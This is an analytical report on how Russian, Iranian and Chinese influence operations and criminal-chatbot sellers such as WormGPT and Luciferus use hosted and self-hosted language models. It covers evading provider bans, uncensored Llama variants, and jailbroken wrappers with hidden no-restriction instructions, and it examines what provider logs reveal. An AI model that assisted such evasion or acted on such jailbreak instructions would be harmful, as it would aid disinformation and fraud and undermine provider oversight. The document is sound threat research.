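By March 2024 the network had twelve more sites, which posed as American, British and French outlets. Together they had published over 19,000 articles, according to Recorded Future's *Russia-Linked CopyCop Uses LLMs to Weaponize Influence Content at Scale* (2024). Each site appeared to post automatically every hour. Many articles contained traces of OpenAI's models, and more than 90 on one site still included the operators' instruction to rewrite French news with a conservative slant against President Macron's government.

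Recorded Future published its findings on 9 May. *Russia-Linked CopyCop Expands to Cover US Elections, Target Political Leaders* (2024) reports that the operators registered nearly all of 120 new web addresses over the next three days. They filled the new sites with more than 1,000 invented journalists and rewrote stories within a day after they first appeared elsewhere. The program they used to count visitors had helped investigators link the old sites, so they left it off the new ones and could no longer measure traffic as closely.

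Almost nobody on social media shared the machine-written articles. The network's successful stories were ones that people had made up and staged. In October 2023 DC Weekly alleged that the Ukrainian president's wife had spent $1.1 million at a Cartier shop in New York. Its evidence was a video interview with someone presented as a former employee of the shop, who was actually a student and beauty salon manager from St Petersburg. The site also helped spread a false story that President Zelensky had bought two yachts with American aid, which members of the US Congress repeated. In April 2024 one post about another invented purchase, that of King Charles's former home, drew more than 250,000 views in a day.

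The automated articles surrounded these stories, so someone who followed a link to the Cartier article landed on what looked like a working newspaper, with that morning's sport, crime and politics. That probably made the planted article more believable, although nobody has measured by how much.

### The move to a private server

In the spring of 2024, Dougan's sites began having trouble using Western AI systems, and one of them, the Chicago Chronicle, lost its web address. The Post reports that he then lobbied Valery Korovin, head of the Moscow institute, for a server that could generate text without Western technology. The GRU officer paid him, and the server was running by that summer.

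It is unclear whether an AI company had banned Dougan's accounts or he had run into another obstacle, such as payment. Either way, losing access to hosted models pushed him towards a local one, as the cost model predicts for a large operation. Other propagandists kept using ChatGPT despite bans.

NewsGuard, a company that tracks disinformation, saw a surge of new output and new sites after the server started. It also counted 64 million views of the network's posts, articles and videos by October 2024, up from 37.7 million in May. The October figure is a running total from September 2023. If the May figure is too, the network gained about 4.7 million views a month before May and 5.3 million a month afterwards, an increase of 12%. That is modest for the last months of a US presidential campaign, and one faked video about the vice-presidential candidate Tim Walz received nearly 5 million views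 in a single day.

Recorded Future's *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025) counts over 300 websites that the network had added in 2025 by September, including 94 aimed at Germany's federal election, at least 141 that posed as French media and 35 for American readers. About a quarter of the French addresses in its appendix are copies of other sites on the list, so the total number of separate new sites is probably closer to 260.

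The network also began publishing in Turkish, Ukrainian and Swahili as Truefact, an invented fact-checking organisation. The operators put little work into these sites. The Turkish and Ukrainian ones still carried the page template's sample title, "The World Times".

### The evidence for self-hosting

Six kinds of evidence suggest that CopyCop runs its own models, though some show only that it uses a language model and few identify which one.

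| Evidence | That the model is local | That it is a Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Leftover model text in articles | Weak | Weak |
| Login page, March 2025 | Moderate | None |
| Script in a television interview | Fairly strong | None |
| Dougan's own statements | Moderate | Moderate |
| Documents seen by the Washington Post | Strong | None |
| US Treasury findings | Strong | None |

An article published on 19 February 2025 on a fake Houston news site included a model's reply to its operator. The reply contained an offer to rewrite a text in JSON, a structured format that publishing software can read, and gave January 2023 as the model's knowledge cutoff. This proves that a model was involved, but not that the network had changed models, because OpenAI's models had left similar remarks in its earlier articles.

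The login page appeared in March 2025 on a web address linked to Dougan. It was for a chat program that is popular with people who run local models but can also connect to hosted ones.

A script that Dougan showed on a computer screen in an interview with French media is better evidence. It restarts a common program for running models locally. He could have staged the scene, and having the program does not prove that he uses it to write the articles. But he also told French media in June 2025 that he used his own models instead of commercial services.

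Dougan had already described his methods at a round table in Moscow in January 2025. He mentioned an uncensored version of Llama and said he had asked TASS, the Russian state news agency, for articles to fine-tune models on. He is an unreliable witness. In March 2024 he claimed to own several of the fake news sites, but that October he told the Post that such sites were not his. He also depended on sponsors, which gave him a reason to exaggerate his technical skill, but he had little to gain from naming the wrong model family.

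The Washington Post's evidence is much stronger. A European intelligence service showed the newspaper more than 150 Russian documents, mostly from March 2021 to August 2024, which record the launch of the server and payments from the GRU officer to Dougan's bank account. The service could choose which documents to show, and Dougan said someone must have fabricated them. Korovin called most of the claims absurd.

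The U.S. Treasury Department came to the same conclusion in *Treasury Sanctions Entities in Iran and Russia That Attempted to Interfere*, a notice issued after the 2024 election. According to the notice, the Moscow institute built a server for its AI tools to avoid foreign hosting companies, which would have blocked it, and GRU money helped pay for the server, at least 100 websites and rent for the apartment that housed the server. The Treasury did not publish its evidence or name the Americans it said had helped. A Russian embassy spokesperson denied any interference, according to an article in the AI Incident Database. The Treasury may have relied on the same documents as the Post, so the two sources may not be fully independent.

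In November 2026 hackers published files from Dougan's devices, which makes it harder to dismiss the earlier documents as forgeries. *Hack Exposes Inner Workings of Russian Influence Operation "Storm-1516"* (Hock, 2026) reports that the same GRU officer regularly sent Dougan proof of payment for running the fake websites in 2022 and 2023. Those payments came before the server, so they support the account of who funded Dougan but provide no evidence about the model.

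This evidence makes it very likely that CopyCop has run local models since mid-2024. Most of the technical clues exist because Dougan talked about his work and left a login page on the open internet. A more discreet operator could run the same system without leaving those clues.

### Which Llama?

The exact model is far less certain. Recorded Future suggests two uncensored models with 8 billion parameters each. It calls them "likely" in its summary, but in the detailed discussion it says only that the network is potentially using one of them.

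The company started from the January 2023 date in the leftover text. It judged Llama 3.1 8B, which has a cut-off date of March 2023, the closest match and picked the two most popular uncensored versions on public download sites.

A model generates its cut-off date like any other text rather than looking it up, and it may repeat a date from another model's output in its training data. Recorded Future acknowledges that such answers can be inexact. It also seems to have confused two releases. Meta's model cards give a cut-off of March 2023 for Llama 3 8B and December 2023 for Llama 3.1 8B, and both of the suggested models are versions of Llama 3. If the leftover date means anything, it points to Llama 3.

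A model's popularity is weak evidence that Dougan, who is in Moscow, installed it. If he did fine-tune a model on TASS articles, the result would not match any model on a public site. The evidence, which is mostly his own word, suggests that he used some version of Llama, but the model's size is unknown.

The model's size affects how easily others could do the same. If it has 8 billion parameters and all 300 sites post once an hour, as the earlier ones did, it would have to write 7,200 articles a day. At 500 words each, that is about 60 word fragments a second, which a single gaming graphics card can manage. A private individual could afford a computer with such a card without the GRU's money. The institute's server may have been more powerful because it also had to make fake video and audio.

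### What the local model cost, and what it bought

The network's software apparently expects each article in JSON. When the model replied in ordinary prose instead, some of its replies went straight onto the websites. One reply described the source text as an unclear mix of topics and requested more context from the operator. A June 2025 "exclusive" about Russian plans for a huge attack on Ukraine ended with a note that the rewrite was meant to be clear and concise.

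Recorded Future suggests that the mistakes probably occur because the changes that stop a model from refusing can also make it worse at following instructions. That is plausible, but Recorded Future has not compared the error rate with the rate when the network used OpenAI's models. Articles from that period also contained leftover instructions, in one case more than 90 times. The simpler explanation is that nobody reads the articles before they are published. In Musser's model, a worker checks every output, but CopyCop evidently saves that wage. The errors help investigators, but they do the network little harm on pages that hardly anyone visits.

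At the Moscow round table, Dougan said there were no very good models for amplifying Russian news and called for training without Western bias. Even an uncensored Llama model was trained mostly on Western text. That should matter little when CopyCop only uses the model to rewrite articles, but more if the model had to produce its own arguments. Dougan was also asking Russian state media for help at the time, so he had a reason to stress the problem.

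By moving to his own Llama models, Dougan got a supply of text that no Western company could cut off. He did not clearly need a local model for the new languages or the political content, because OpenAI's models had already translated French and Russian articles and added the required slant. Running the models himself also made the work harder for Western providers to detect, as Clint Watts of Microsoft told the Post. But researchers kept finding the websites through shared servers and registration patterns, and all 35 new American sites almost certainly sat on one server.

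The 300 websites can also cite one another as sources. On 25 June 2025 a fake French outlet published an article. Two days later its sister site Green Armenia, which impersonated Armenia's Green Party, cited the article as "French media reports" and accused the French nuclear company Orano of plotting to bury waste in a national park. Generating text with a language model makes it easy to keep dozens of such outlets looking active until the operators need one.

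### Who brings the readers

By September, only six of the 35 American sites that the network registered in January 2025 had carried an original planted story or been mentioned on social media. The other 29 had only republished rewritten news. The network often keeps sites in reserve and may be saving some of these for an election, but so far most of the machine-written text has gone unnoticed.

When CopyCop's stories spread, it is because pro-Russian influencers post them on several platforms. In one case, two influencers published the same words within 20 minutes of each other. In November 2025 the network built a copy of the New York Post's gossip pages to claim that Zelensky had bought Bill Cosby's former townhouse for $29 million. Euromaidan Press' *Russia's biggest disinformation machine isn't RT* (2025) cites 19.8 million views across 5,087 posts, an average of about 3,900 each. That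 story needed only one convincing page, which a person could have written in an hour.

CopyCop's articles may have an effect that view counts miss, because search engines and chatbots also use text from websites. Dougan said in January 2025 that he wanted to influence what AI models learn about Russia. A program can treat a claim as well supported because it appears on dozens of sites, if it does not detect that they share an owner. If that works, articles without human readers could still be worth publishing. Recorded Future regards this as a serious risk, but its evidence concerns Dougan's intentions and does not show how often chatbots repeat CopyCop's stories.

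Llama appears to have added little risk for human audiences. Without it, the network could have gone back to copying articles, as DC Weekly did before September 2023, or looked for another hosted model. Its fake witnesses and influencers would have worked just as well without Llama. Running the model locally mainly spared the operators from finding a new source of text each time a provider shut them out.

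### The network in 2026

Storm-1516 remained active through 2026 and put more emphasis on video. Microsoft recorded over 1,000 AI-generated videos for the network in the first three months of the year, according to The Ukrainian Week's *Storm-1516 and rise of Russia's disinformation networks*. A text model like Llama cannot make videos, so the network must use other tools for its most visible work.

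The network's targets included state elections in eastern Germany and, in September, the Baltic states, where the research group DFRLab documented an operation. YAC News' *Russian Storm-1516 influence operation boosts Trump and GOP, targets Democratic Senate candidates* (2026) reports false claims about three Democratic candidates shortly before the US midterm elections. The European Union had imposed sanctions on Dougan and others the year before, with no obvious effect on the network's output.

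Dougan seems to have done less well than the network. In *Johnny on the spot* (2026), Lyndell draws on Dougan's hacked messages and reports that he earned almost nothing from his work and that his contacts in the security services had grown tired of him. If that is right, the network kept expanding while the man who built its text-generation system lost influence, which suggests that the system was not its most valuable part. In March 2026 he was complaining to friends about a new threat to his internet access from Russia's own regulator, which had begun to block Telegram and restrict tools for getting around such blocks.

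## Influence operations that stayed on ChatGPT

CopyCop moved to a local model, but few other publicly known state-linked operators have followed. In October 2026, more than three years after LLaMA leaked, OpenAI was still banning Russian and Iranian propagandists from ChatGPT. They could have downloaded a model good enough for most of their writing, but they used a service that kept a record of their requests. Their choice is the main evidence against the view that open weights have made providers' controls pointless.

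### A false research centre and seven false journalists

OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published on 8 October 2026, describes two groups of accounts. OpenAI called the Russian group "Dark Clark". Its operators wanted to damage Ukraine's reputation in Latin America and influence politics in countries such as Argentina and Bolivia. They ran the Social Research Center, which claimed to study the Indian diaspora in the region, and appeared to control it through an invented person called Mia Clark.

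*OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that the centre recruited local researchers, who produced much of what it published and apparently did not know they were working for Russians. The operators mainly used ChatGPT to write reports to an unknown superior. In most cases, OpenAI did not see them create campaign content with its models, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). The exceptions included forged "leaked" documents and scripts for audio recordings, some of which circulated online.

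Other deceptions needed little more than an email account. The operators claimed to have impersonated a regional education authority using a fake email address. In *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin’s Network*, Lautman (2026) adds that they tricked schools into holding events that could serve as anti-Ukrainian propaganda.

Some of the false stories spread widely enough that fact-checkers examined them and officials denied them. OpenAI put the operation in Category 5 of the Breakout Scale, which rates the reach of influence operations from 1 to 6, and had never disrupted one at that level before. ChatGPT apparently wrote little of the propaganda in this operation, the one that spread furthest. The operators may have written more of it with another model, and OpenAI would not have seen that.

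The Iranian group, "Bogus Bylines", invented seven journalists and used their names to pitch articles about the conflict between the United States and Iran. OpenAI found nearly 100 of their articles in about a dozen outlets, mostly small and midsize, from July 2025 to October 2026. ChatGPT improved the drafts, wrote the pitches to editors and helped with internal reports. It also wrote batches of social media comments in English and Persian, which got few likes, views or replies. The articles did better because the outlets already had readers. One outlet had almost 2 million Facebook followers, though that figure doesn't measure how many of them read the articles.

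OpenAI's own verdict was that both operations "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age", with AI making some of the work easier.

A Russian case from August had a similar structure but less success. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) reports that the campaign used ChatGPT mainly to write posts promoting the International Burke Institute, a supposed community of experts in Israel with a "sovereignty index" that favored Russia. The articles on the institute's website did not come from ChatGPT. OpenAI checked 36 of them and found copies of 34 elsewhere online. The site credited one article, on migration policy, to an Australian professor of food science. Most posts got few views, and OpenAI rated the campaign at the lower end of Category 3.

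OpenAI's February 2026 report, *Disrupting malicious uses of our models*, contains better evidence about what determines reach. A user linked to Rybar, a Russian network with 1.4 million subscribers on its main Telegram channel, got seven tweets from ChatGPT with a single prompt. OpenAI found six of them on X, each posted by a different account. One posted by an account with over 600,000 followers drew more than 150,000 views, while another posted by an account with 827 followers drew 57. Six tweets are a small sample, but they all came from the same model and prompt, so the choice of model can't explain the difference.

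### Operators who combined models

Some operators used hosted and open-weight models together. Axios' *Foreign adversaries are using multiple AI tools to power hacks* (2025) reports that they often planned with ChatGPT and carried out the plan with other models. The table adds cases from OpenAI's February report and from Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers nine influence operations that used Claude.

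| Operator | Use of ChatGPT or Claude | Use of another model |
|---|---|---|
| User linked to Chinese law enforcement | ChatGPT: editing status reports | DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5, run locally: monitoring, profiling, translation, content |
| Chinese-language phishing accounts | ChatGPT: researching and refining the automation | DeepSeek: running it |
| Russian influence operation | ChatGPT: writing video prompts | An unnamed model: making the videos |
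| Russian-linked writer on African politics | ChatGPT: articles and posts | Google's hosted Gemini: images |
| Fake-news producer in Bangladesh | Claude: headlines, stories, image prompts | Probably a hosted image model |

Only the operation in the first row clearly combined a hosted model with local ones. DeepSeek also offers a hosted service, so the people behind the phishing accounts may not have planned to run the model themselves. In the last three rows, the operators wanted pictures or video and chose tools that make them, which is weak evidence of whether they were trying to avoid oversight.

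The Chinese user described a programme of "cyber special operations" against dissidents and foreign critics. In mid-October 2025 the user asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign against Sanae Takaichi, who soon afterwards became Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused. At the end of the month the user asked it to polish a status report, which described a campaign with much the same outline already under way. The refusal delayed the campaign by about two weeks at most. The related posts that OpenAI found online did not appear to come from its models.

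The details about local models come from the user's own reports, and OpenAI could not confirm them. If they are accurate, the programme had moved most of its AI work onto machines that no provider could monitor. At least one member of staff still used ChatGPT to edit paperwork, but banning that account would then have had almost no effect on the programme's output.

### Why operators stay

None of these operators has explained why they kept using hosted models, so the reasons have to be inferred from how they worked.

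Many of these operations needed very little text. The Iranian network placed fewer than two articles a week. In Musser's cost model, a small operation saves almost nothing by switching to an open model. An employee who wants a report edited also has no reason to spend an afternoon setting one up. Hosted models took some effort to reach too, because OpenAI blocks access from Russia and Anthropic blocks it from Iran. But operators only had to get around these blocks once, which they did with VPNs, services that hide a user's location. Some of Anthropic's Iranian users also registered with foreign phone numbers.

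Low volume can't be the whole explanation. Anthropic also banned a French advertising agency, LKM Company, that had used Claude to fill about 70 fake news websites with at least 8,913 articles in some 20 languages. The work was much like CopyCop's, and a local model could probably have done it. But LKM could easily access Claude from France, so it had less reason to look for an alternative until the ban.

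Better writing in foreign languages is another plausible reason to stay on ChatGPT. The people behind the Burke Institute wrote to ChatGPT in Russian, asked for posts in English and told it to remove any signs that they were Russian. Mistakes in the parts of the operation that did not come from ChatGPT suggest why they used it. The institute's website called Germany's "traffic-light coalition" the "Svetofor coalition", from the Russian for traffic light, and a supposedly American Telegram channel offered "a totally unhackneyed perspective on hazzy". These mistakes suggest that ChatGPT has an advantage over poor machine translation, but a recent open model would probably have avoided them too. The quality gap matters more to someone pitching an article to an editor than to someone posting fifty-word comments.

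Replacing banned accounts also costs operators little. One person in Bangladesh rotated through 29 Claude accounts while producing at least 1,500 headlines and 300 false stories. Musser's midpoint estimate for the cost of losing an account is $6.84, so even if Anthropic had closed all 29, replacing them would have cost about $200, less than a tenth of the price of a $2,500 graphics card. The June 2025 edition of OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* lists the return of Storm-2035, an Iranian network OpenAI had banned the year before, as "recidivist influence activity". Operators can also switch to another hosted service. Axios reports that one actor OpenAI had disrupted later appeared in an Anthropic threat report, and a tip from OpenAI about returning users led Anthropic to a Kenyan operation on Claude.

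Some operators seem to choose American AI services out of habit, though habit is harder to separate from convenience. In June 2026 OpenAI exposed two China-linked operations that used ChatGPT to produce material about American AI, including complaints that data centres raise electricity bills. FOX 29's *How China-linked operatives used ChatGPT to sway Americans on 2 issues* includes a remark that it was ironic for them to use American AI when Chinese models were available. Other users seem to have treated these services as ordinary office software. Staff at an Iranian state body used Claude to plan the Supreme Leader's funeral, and a worker in a Cambodian romance scam, who gave their occupation as "scammer", asked ChatGPT for tax advice.

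Low volume and weak penalties are the most convincing explanations for why operators stayed on ChatGPT, because they would give even an operator who knew all about local models a good reason to stay.

### What the reports leave out

These explanations are based on operators who stayed on ChatGPT and were caught, since providers have no records of what people do with local models. In *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2025), OpenAI acknowledges that it is "one AI company among many". The reports show that some operations stayed, but not what share.

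The number of detections is also hard to interpret. If H operations use a provider's models and the provider catches a proportion d of them, it will report

$$D = dH$$

A fall in the number of influence operations OpenAI detects could mean that its controls worked, that operators switched to local models, or that detection got worse. Suppose 60 operations use ChatGPT and OpenAI catches a third of them, so it reports 20 cases. If 30 of the 60 switch to local models the next year and OpenAI still catches a third of the rest, it reports 10 cases, although there are as many operations as before. It would also report 10 if those 30 operators had given up propaganda, or if all 60 had stayed on ChatGPT and OpenAI had caught only a sixth of them.

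If AI companies found fewer covert networks while social media companies kept removing as many as before, the operators probably had not given up. They might have switched to local models or learned to hide better from the AI companies, but we could not tell which from the removals alone.

Providers also choose which cases to publish, so neither Anthropic's nor OpenAI's reports are a random sample even of the misuse on their own services. Anthropic describes its cases as the most notable and novel ones it found. The October 2025 edition of OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* counts over 40 disrupted networks since February 2024, but that total includes hackers and scammers as well as propagandists.

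Careless operators are probably over-represented too. Anthropic's Iranian users hid their location with VPNs but repeatedly told Claude their institutions and jobs. More disciplined operators are harder to catch on a hosted model and may also be more likely to run a local one.

### What investigators read in the logs

When a propagandist stops using a hosted model, the provider can no longer ban them or see their paperwork. Losing access to the paperwork can matter more, since bans often achieved little.

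Staff in several of these operations used ChatGPT to write reports for their managers. Michigan Public's *OpenAI takes down covert operations tied to China and other countries* (2025) describes a Chinese operation that used ChatGPT to write a performance review explaining how staff had built and run the operation. OpenAI then found that the network's behaviour on social media closely matched the review. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes work reports that covered how the operators tried to avoid detection. According to Huo's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026), the "Dark Clark" reports gave details of campaigns that nobody had previously attributed to Russia.

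The most detailed case is the Chinese law enforcement programme, although CyberScoop notes that there is evidence of only one ChatGPT account. That user's reports described 300 operators in one province, equivalent teams in others, thousands of social media accounts and more than 100 tactics, including forging documents from an American court and spreading a false obituary of a living dissident. Investigators could check some of these claims. The user mentioned a website called the "pro-Japan exhibition hall", and OpenAI recognised the name from a site it had linked in 2024 to Spamouflage, a long-running Chinese influence operation. Investigators also traced a hashtag from the report on the Takaichi campaign to posts on X, Pixiv and Blogspot.

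The reports also contained a fairly honest measure of failure. The user's unit had made more than 50,000 posts on over 200 Western platforms, and fewer than 150 of them (under 0.3%) had received more than 300 shares or comments. Outside researchers could not easily have calculated this, because they would first have had to find all the posts.

Such documents should be read with care, since people writing to their superiors have a reason to exaggerate. The Chinese user credited the programme with getting dissidents' accounts restricted. OpenAI could see that X had restricted one of the accounts but could not confirm that the programme was the cause. Logs are also better evidence of plans than of results. Anthropic often sees an operation while the operators are still building it, but must rely on social networks and outside researchers to learn what happened after the content was published.

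With a local model, the drafts stay on the operator's machine. Researchers can still find the websites and fake accounts, as they did with CopyCop, but CopyCop's internal documents reached the public only through a European intelligence service and a hack. Few operations will attract that much attention. The Chinese programme's reported use of local models became public only because someone used ChatGPT for the monthly report.

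Musser's model leaves out this benefit of monitoring because it counts only the propagandist's costs. By that measure, a provider loses little when stricter detection drives a large operation to an open model, but it may lose the best source of information on how the operation works. Refusals can also deprive a provider of information. ChatGPT was right to refuse to plan the campaign against Takaichi, but if it had also refused to edit the status reports, OpenAI might never have learned that the campaign went ahead.

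## WormGPT and the trade in criminal chatbots

Unlike CopyCop, most small-time fraudsters have no sponsor to pay for a server and no operator who can run models on it. Since 2023, sellers on hacking forums and Telegram have offered them subscriptions to chatbots that supposedly answer any request. The first famous one was WormGPT, which its seller said ran on GPT-J, the small open-weight model from 2021. If open models had made fraud much easier, this trade should be one of the first places to see the effect. But WormGPT closed after six weeks, and there is little evidence that it or its successors helped anyone commit fraud.

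### Six weeks of WormGPT

A forum user called "Last" began advertising WormGPT on 28 June 2023 as an alternative to ChatGPT for criminals. A subscription cost €100 a month or €550 a year, and a private installation cost €5,000, according to Outpost24's *Dark AI tools*. SOCRadar's *WormGPT* (2023) reports that WormGPT's Telegram channel gained 5,000 subscribers within days. Both companies sell monitoring of criminal forums, so they benefit when customers worry about what is for sale there.

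Last told a potential buyer that WormGPT was GPT-J trained further on data from several sources, mostly about malware. According to SOCRadar, he also said users found it better than GPT-3.5 at handling errors. That is hard to believe, because GPT-J has only 6 billion parameters and its developers had compared it only with a mid-sized GPT-3. Training on malware would also do little to improve fraudulent emails to accounts departments.

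WormGPT's reputation as a fraud tool comes largely from one email. In July 2023 the email security company SlashNext asked it for an email pressing an account manager to pay a fake invoice. SlashNext's researcher called the result "remarkably persuasive but also strategically cunning". Warminsky repeated the phrase in *By criminals, for criminals*, as did other journalists. Kelley's original post, *WormGPT* (2023), ends by offering readers a demonstration of SlashNext's product against business email compromise.

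The test showed that WormGPT would write such an email, but not that the email would deceive anyone, because SlashNext judged it without trying it on recipients. When the journalist Brian Krebs's website reproduced the email, some readers thought it had all the usual warning signs. An ordinary chatbot would probably have written something similar if asked for a normal payment reminder.

On 8 August Krebs on Security (2023) identified Last as Rafael Morais, a 23-year-old Portuguese programmer, by tracing one of his old forum nicknames to social media accounts. Morais said in an interview that about 200 customers had paid. He also said that anyone who tested WormGPT could see it was no different from other uncensored models, apart from its large dataset.

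Morais said that by then he had blocked several subjects on WormGPT, including ransomware and financial crime. He said he was also working on blocking business email compromise, and that the chatbot now usually gave incomplete answers about it. On the forums, Last was still promising buyers malware that antivirus programs would miss.

The day after Krebs's article, Last announced the end of the project and blamed the publicity. In his farewell message, he called WormGPT "nothing more than an unrestricted ChatGPT" and pointed out that anyone could get similar results from GPT-J.

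| Statement about WormGPT | Who made it | Support |
|---|---|---|
| It ran on GPT-J | The seller | His word, though he repeated it when it made the product look ordinary |
| It had extra training on malware | The seller | His word |
| About 200 people paid | The seller | His word |
| It would write an invoice fraud email | SlashNext | One example |
| The email was unusually persuasive | SlashNext | The researcher's opinion |

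The project took in €20,000 if all 200 customers bought one month of access, and €110,000 if they all bought a year. Either sum is large for a student project but small next to the proceeds of fraud. Neither Krebs nor Outpost24 describes a victim who lost money to an email generated by WormGPT.

The customers were also paying for an old model, because the much better LLaMA had leaked four months before WormGPT went on sale.

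### Rivals that may never have worked

In late July 2023 another seller, CanadianKingpin12, advertised FraudGPT for $90 a month and soon added three more chatbots with similar names. Starting on 3 August, the seller deleted the advertisements for all four. Schwartz (2023), in *Inside the Rise of ‘Dark’ AI Tools*, reports that researchers at Trend Micro found promotional material and demonstration videos but no concrete proof that any of the chatbots worked. The researchers suspected that they were either scams or wrappers around other models.

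A wrapper is a service that passes the customer's question to somebody else's model and returns the answer. The customer sees the wrapper's own branding, but ChatGPT or another hosted model does the writing, often through a stolen account and with added instructions, known as jailbreaks, meant to stop it from refusing. A wrapper costs little to build, but it stops working when the provider closes the account or blocks the jailbreak.

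Trend Micro, like most companies that study this market, sells security software. Its scepticism about FraudGPT is more convincing because alarm about the tool would have been better for its business.

There are also fewer models than brand names. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026) describes an earlier study that examined 212 criminal services in 2023 and traced them to eight underlying services.

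### The trade in 2026

Prices have fallen since WormGPT, and sellers now use both open-weight and hosted models.

| Service | Price | Model underneath | Paying customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| WormGPT, 2023 | €100 a month | GPT-J, according to the seller | About 200, according to the seller |
| FraudGPT, 2023 | $90 a month | Unknown, possibly a hosted model or none | No reliable figure |
| MessiahGPT, 2026 | $8 a month | Unknown | No figure |
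| Luciferus, 2026 | $22 to $75 a month | Possibly Qwen, which is open-weight | No figure |
| Kriminal, 2026 | Five price levels | Grok, which is hosted | No figure |
| Unnamed service, reported in 2026 | $60 to $700 for services of this type | An open-weight Mistral model | About 200, according to a leak |

Luciferus appeared on a Russian-language hacking forum in August 2026. Its seller claimed to have his own 120-billion-parameter model. *Uncensored AI sold on hacking forum* (Markovic, 2026) reports that the security company Sophos believes, with low confidence, that Luciferus is built on Qwen, Alibaba's open-weight model family. The forum advertisement listed prices of $35 to $75 a month, while the service's website listed plans with different names at $22 to $47.

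Sophos tested Luciferus with one request, for a simple program that gives an attacker remote control of a computer. The cheapest version supplied code and an explanation in Russian. Sophos did not run the code, so the test shows that the chatbot doesn't refuse such requests but doesn't show that its code works. Sophos also did not compare Luciferus with a free model, and neither did SlashNext when it tested WormGPT.

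Cost alone makes the seller's claim to have built the model unlikely. Musser put the cost of training a model like GPT-3 at $4.6 million. Even at $75 a month, the seller would need more than 5,000 subscribers for a year to recover that. Anyone can download for free an open model of about the advertised size.

MessiahGPT is the cheapest of these services, at eight dollars a month according to *ChatGPT для плохих парней* (Antipov, 2026). The security company Trellix, which drew attention to it, says its sellers advertise help with ransomware, phishing kits and malware, according to *‘MessiahGPT’ AI Service Promises Ransomware, Phishing Kits, and Malware* (Ticong, 2026). These are the sellers' claims. The price doesn't show which model the service uses, because sellers could profit at eight dollars from either a small open model or stolen access to a hosted one.

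Kriminal, a clearer case, promises customers "no filters, no guardrails" and operates on the open web, where Google lists it. According to Todd's *Uncensored AI Service Tied to Grok, Despite Its No-Jailbreak Claims*, ThreatDown, another security vendor, found that Kriminal was reselling jailbroken access to Grok, the hosted model from Elon Musk's xAI. The service did not rely on open weights, although its advertising resembles that of Luciferus.

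### Inside a leaked service

The most informative evidence about what buyers receive is the leaked source code of one criminal chatbot. The Russian security company Positive Technologies and ITMO University in St Petersburg studied the code, and their findings came out in December. Kommersant's *В даркнете продают обычные нейросети под видом «хакерского ИИ» за $60–700* (2026) summarises them.

The service had more than 4,000 registered users, about 200 of whom had paid. It ran on an open Mistral model, which answered questions by summarizing publicly available articles on computer security. The model had hidden instructions to act like an AI without restrictions. The seller had also advertised automatic network scanning and the creation of viruses that keep changing their form, but had made up both features.

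Vedomosti's *В даркнете начали продавать нейросети под видом специального ИИ для взломов* (2026) describes the products as ordinary, safe models that buyers overpay for. CNews' *Начинающим злоумышленникам продают обычные нейросети под видом хакерского ПО* (2026) adds that the usual customers are beginners.

Positive Technologies' finding that this chatbot did not really produce such viruses is fairly credible, because the company sells protection against hackers and a chatbot that did produce them would have been better advertising for its products. The finding covers only one service, though, and its operators were careless enough to lose their code.

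The number of customers matches what Morais claimed for WormGPT three years earlier. In both cases many people showed interest but few paid. About 5% of registered users paid here, compared with at most 4% of WormGPT's Telegram subscribers, some of whom were presumably journalists and security researchers.

### Why people pay for something free

Some of the demand for criminal chatbots comes from people who lack the hardware to run a good model at home. A fraudster with an old laptop may need a $2,500 graphics card, which is the price of 26 years of MessiahGPT. But many ordinary computers can run a model that writes plausible invoice emails, such as gpt-oss-20b.

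Subscribing to a criminal chatbot takes a few minutes, while setting up a model takes an afternoon. People who can do the setup themselves have little use for the sellers. *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, a 2025 study of uncensored models in crime, found 32 listings involving such models among 16,106 from three forums. Of these, 20 (62.5%) promoted finished applications, including WormGPT. In the other 12, skilled users shared instructions for building a local application. The search relied on the names of known uncensored models, so it would have missed a seller who, like the one behind Luciferus, pretends to have trained his own.

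Many buyers probably don't know that free models exist, or can't tell them from the product on sale. One reader of Krebs's article asked how WormGPT could have any customers when a web search would turn up a dozen uncensored models. Sellers advertise products that sound more specialised, and a beginner who has never used a hacking tool can't easily judge whether a chatbot has had special training in crime.

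Some of the appeal of these chatbots is social. Hughes and colleagues compare them to other things newcomers buy to feel like hackers, such as guides and gadgets with little practical use. Forum users posted excitedly that a chatbot would discuss crime, but the conversations they shared were mostly very general.

Subscribers also give up privacy, the main advantage of a local model. Their requests go to a server controlled by a stranger who, unlike ChatGPT's provider, has no reputation to protect and no security department. In July 2023 a WormGPT customer published the address of the program that answered subscribers' requests. The program had no password, so anyone with the address could use the chatbot for free. Outpost24 also used badly redacted screenshots that Last had posted to identify the machine hosting the customers' login page.

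Selling access to an open-weight model through a service can restore some of the control its developer gave up, because the service can be shut down. One journalistic investigation was enough to close WormGPT, although EleutherAI could not withdraw the underlying model, GPT-J. The closure had limited effect because WormGPT's farewell message named the model, which customers could then download themselves.

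### Cheating the customers

Buyers of criminal software can't take the seller to court, and many sellers exploit this. People who bought a year's access to WormGPT got six weeks at most. While it was running, Last and the developer, who used the name Darkstux, promoted it through separate channels. Last warned that every seller outside his own two forum threads was a reseller or a scammer. Outpost24 saw fake Telegram channels that took money for access and delivered nothing.

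By 2026 the fraudsters had moved on to more popular products. Hughes and colleagues observed a marked increase in sellers offering access to Anthropic's Claude, or upgrades to its most expensive plan, that they did not have. Forum users also noticed the increase.

Advertisements are a poor measure of what criminals can do, because sellers want their chatbots to sound dangerous, and so do the security companies that sell protection against them. Hughes and colleagues warn that security companies have clear incentives to present small experiments as major developments. When a journalist repeats a security company's summary of an advertisement, both the seller and the company have already shaped the claim.

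### Open models or stolen accounts?

One account of the market is that open-weight models have enabled unskilled people to commit cybercrime. A competing account is that most criminals have little interest in open models and instead buy and sell jailbreaks and stolen accounts for hosted ones.

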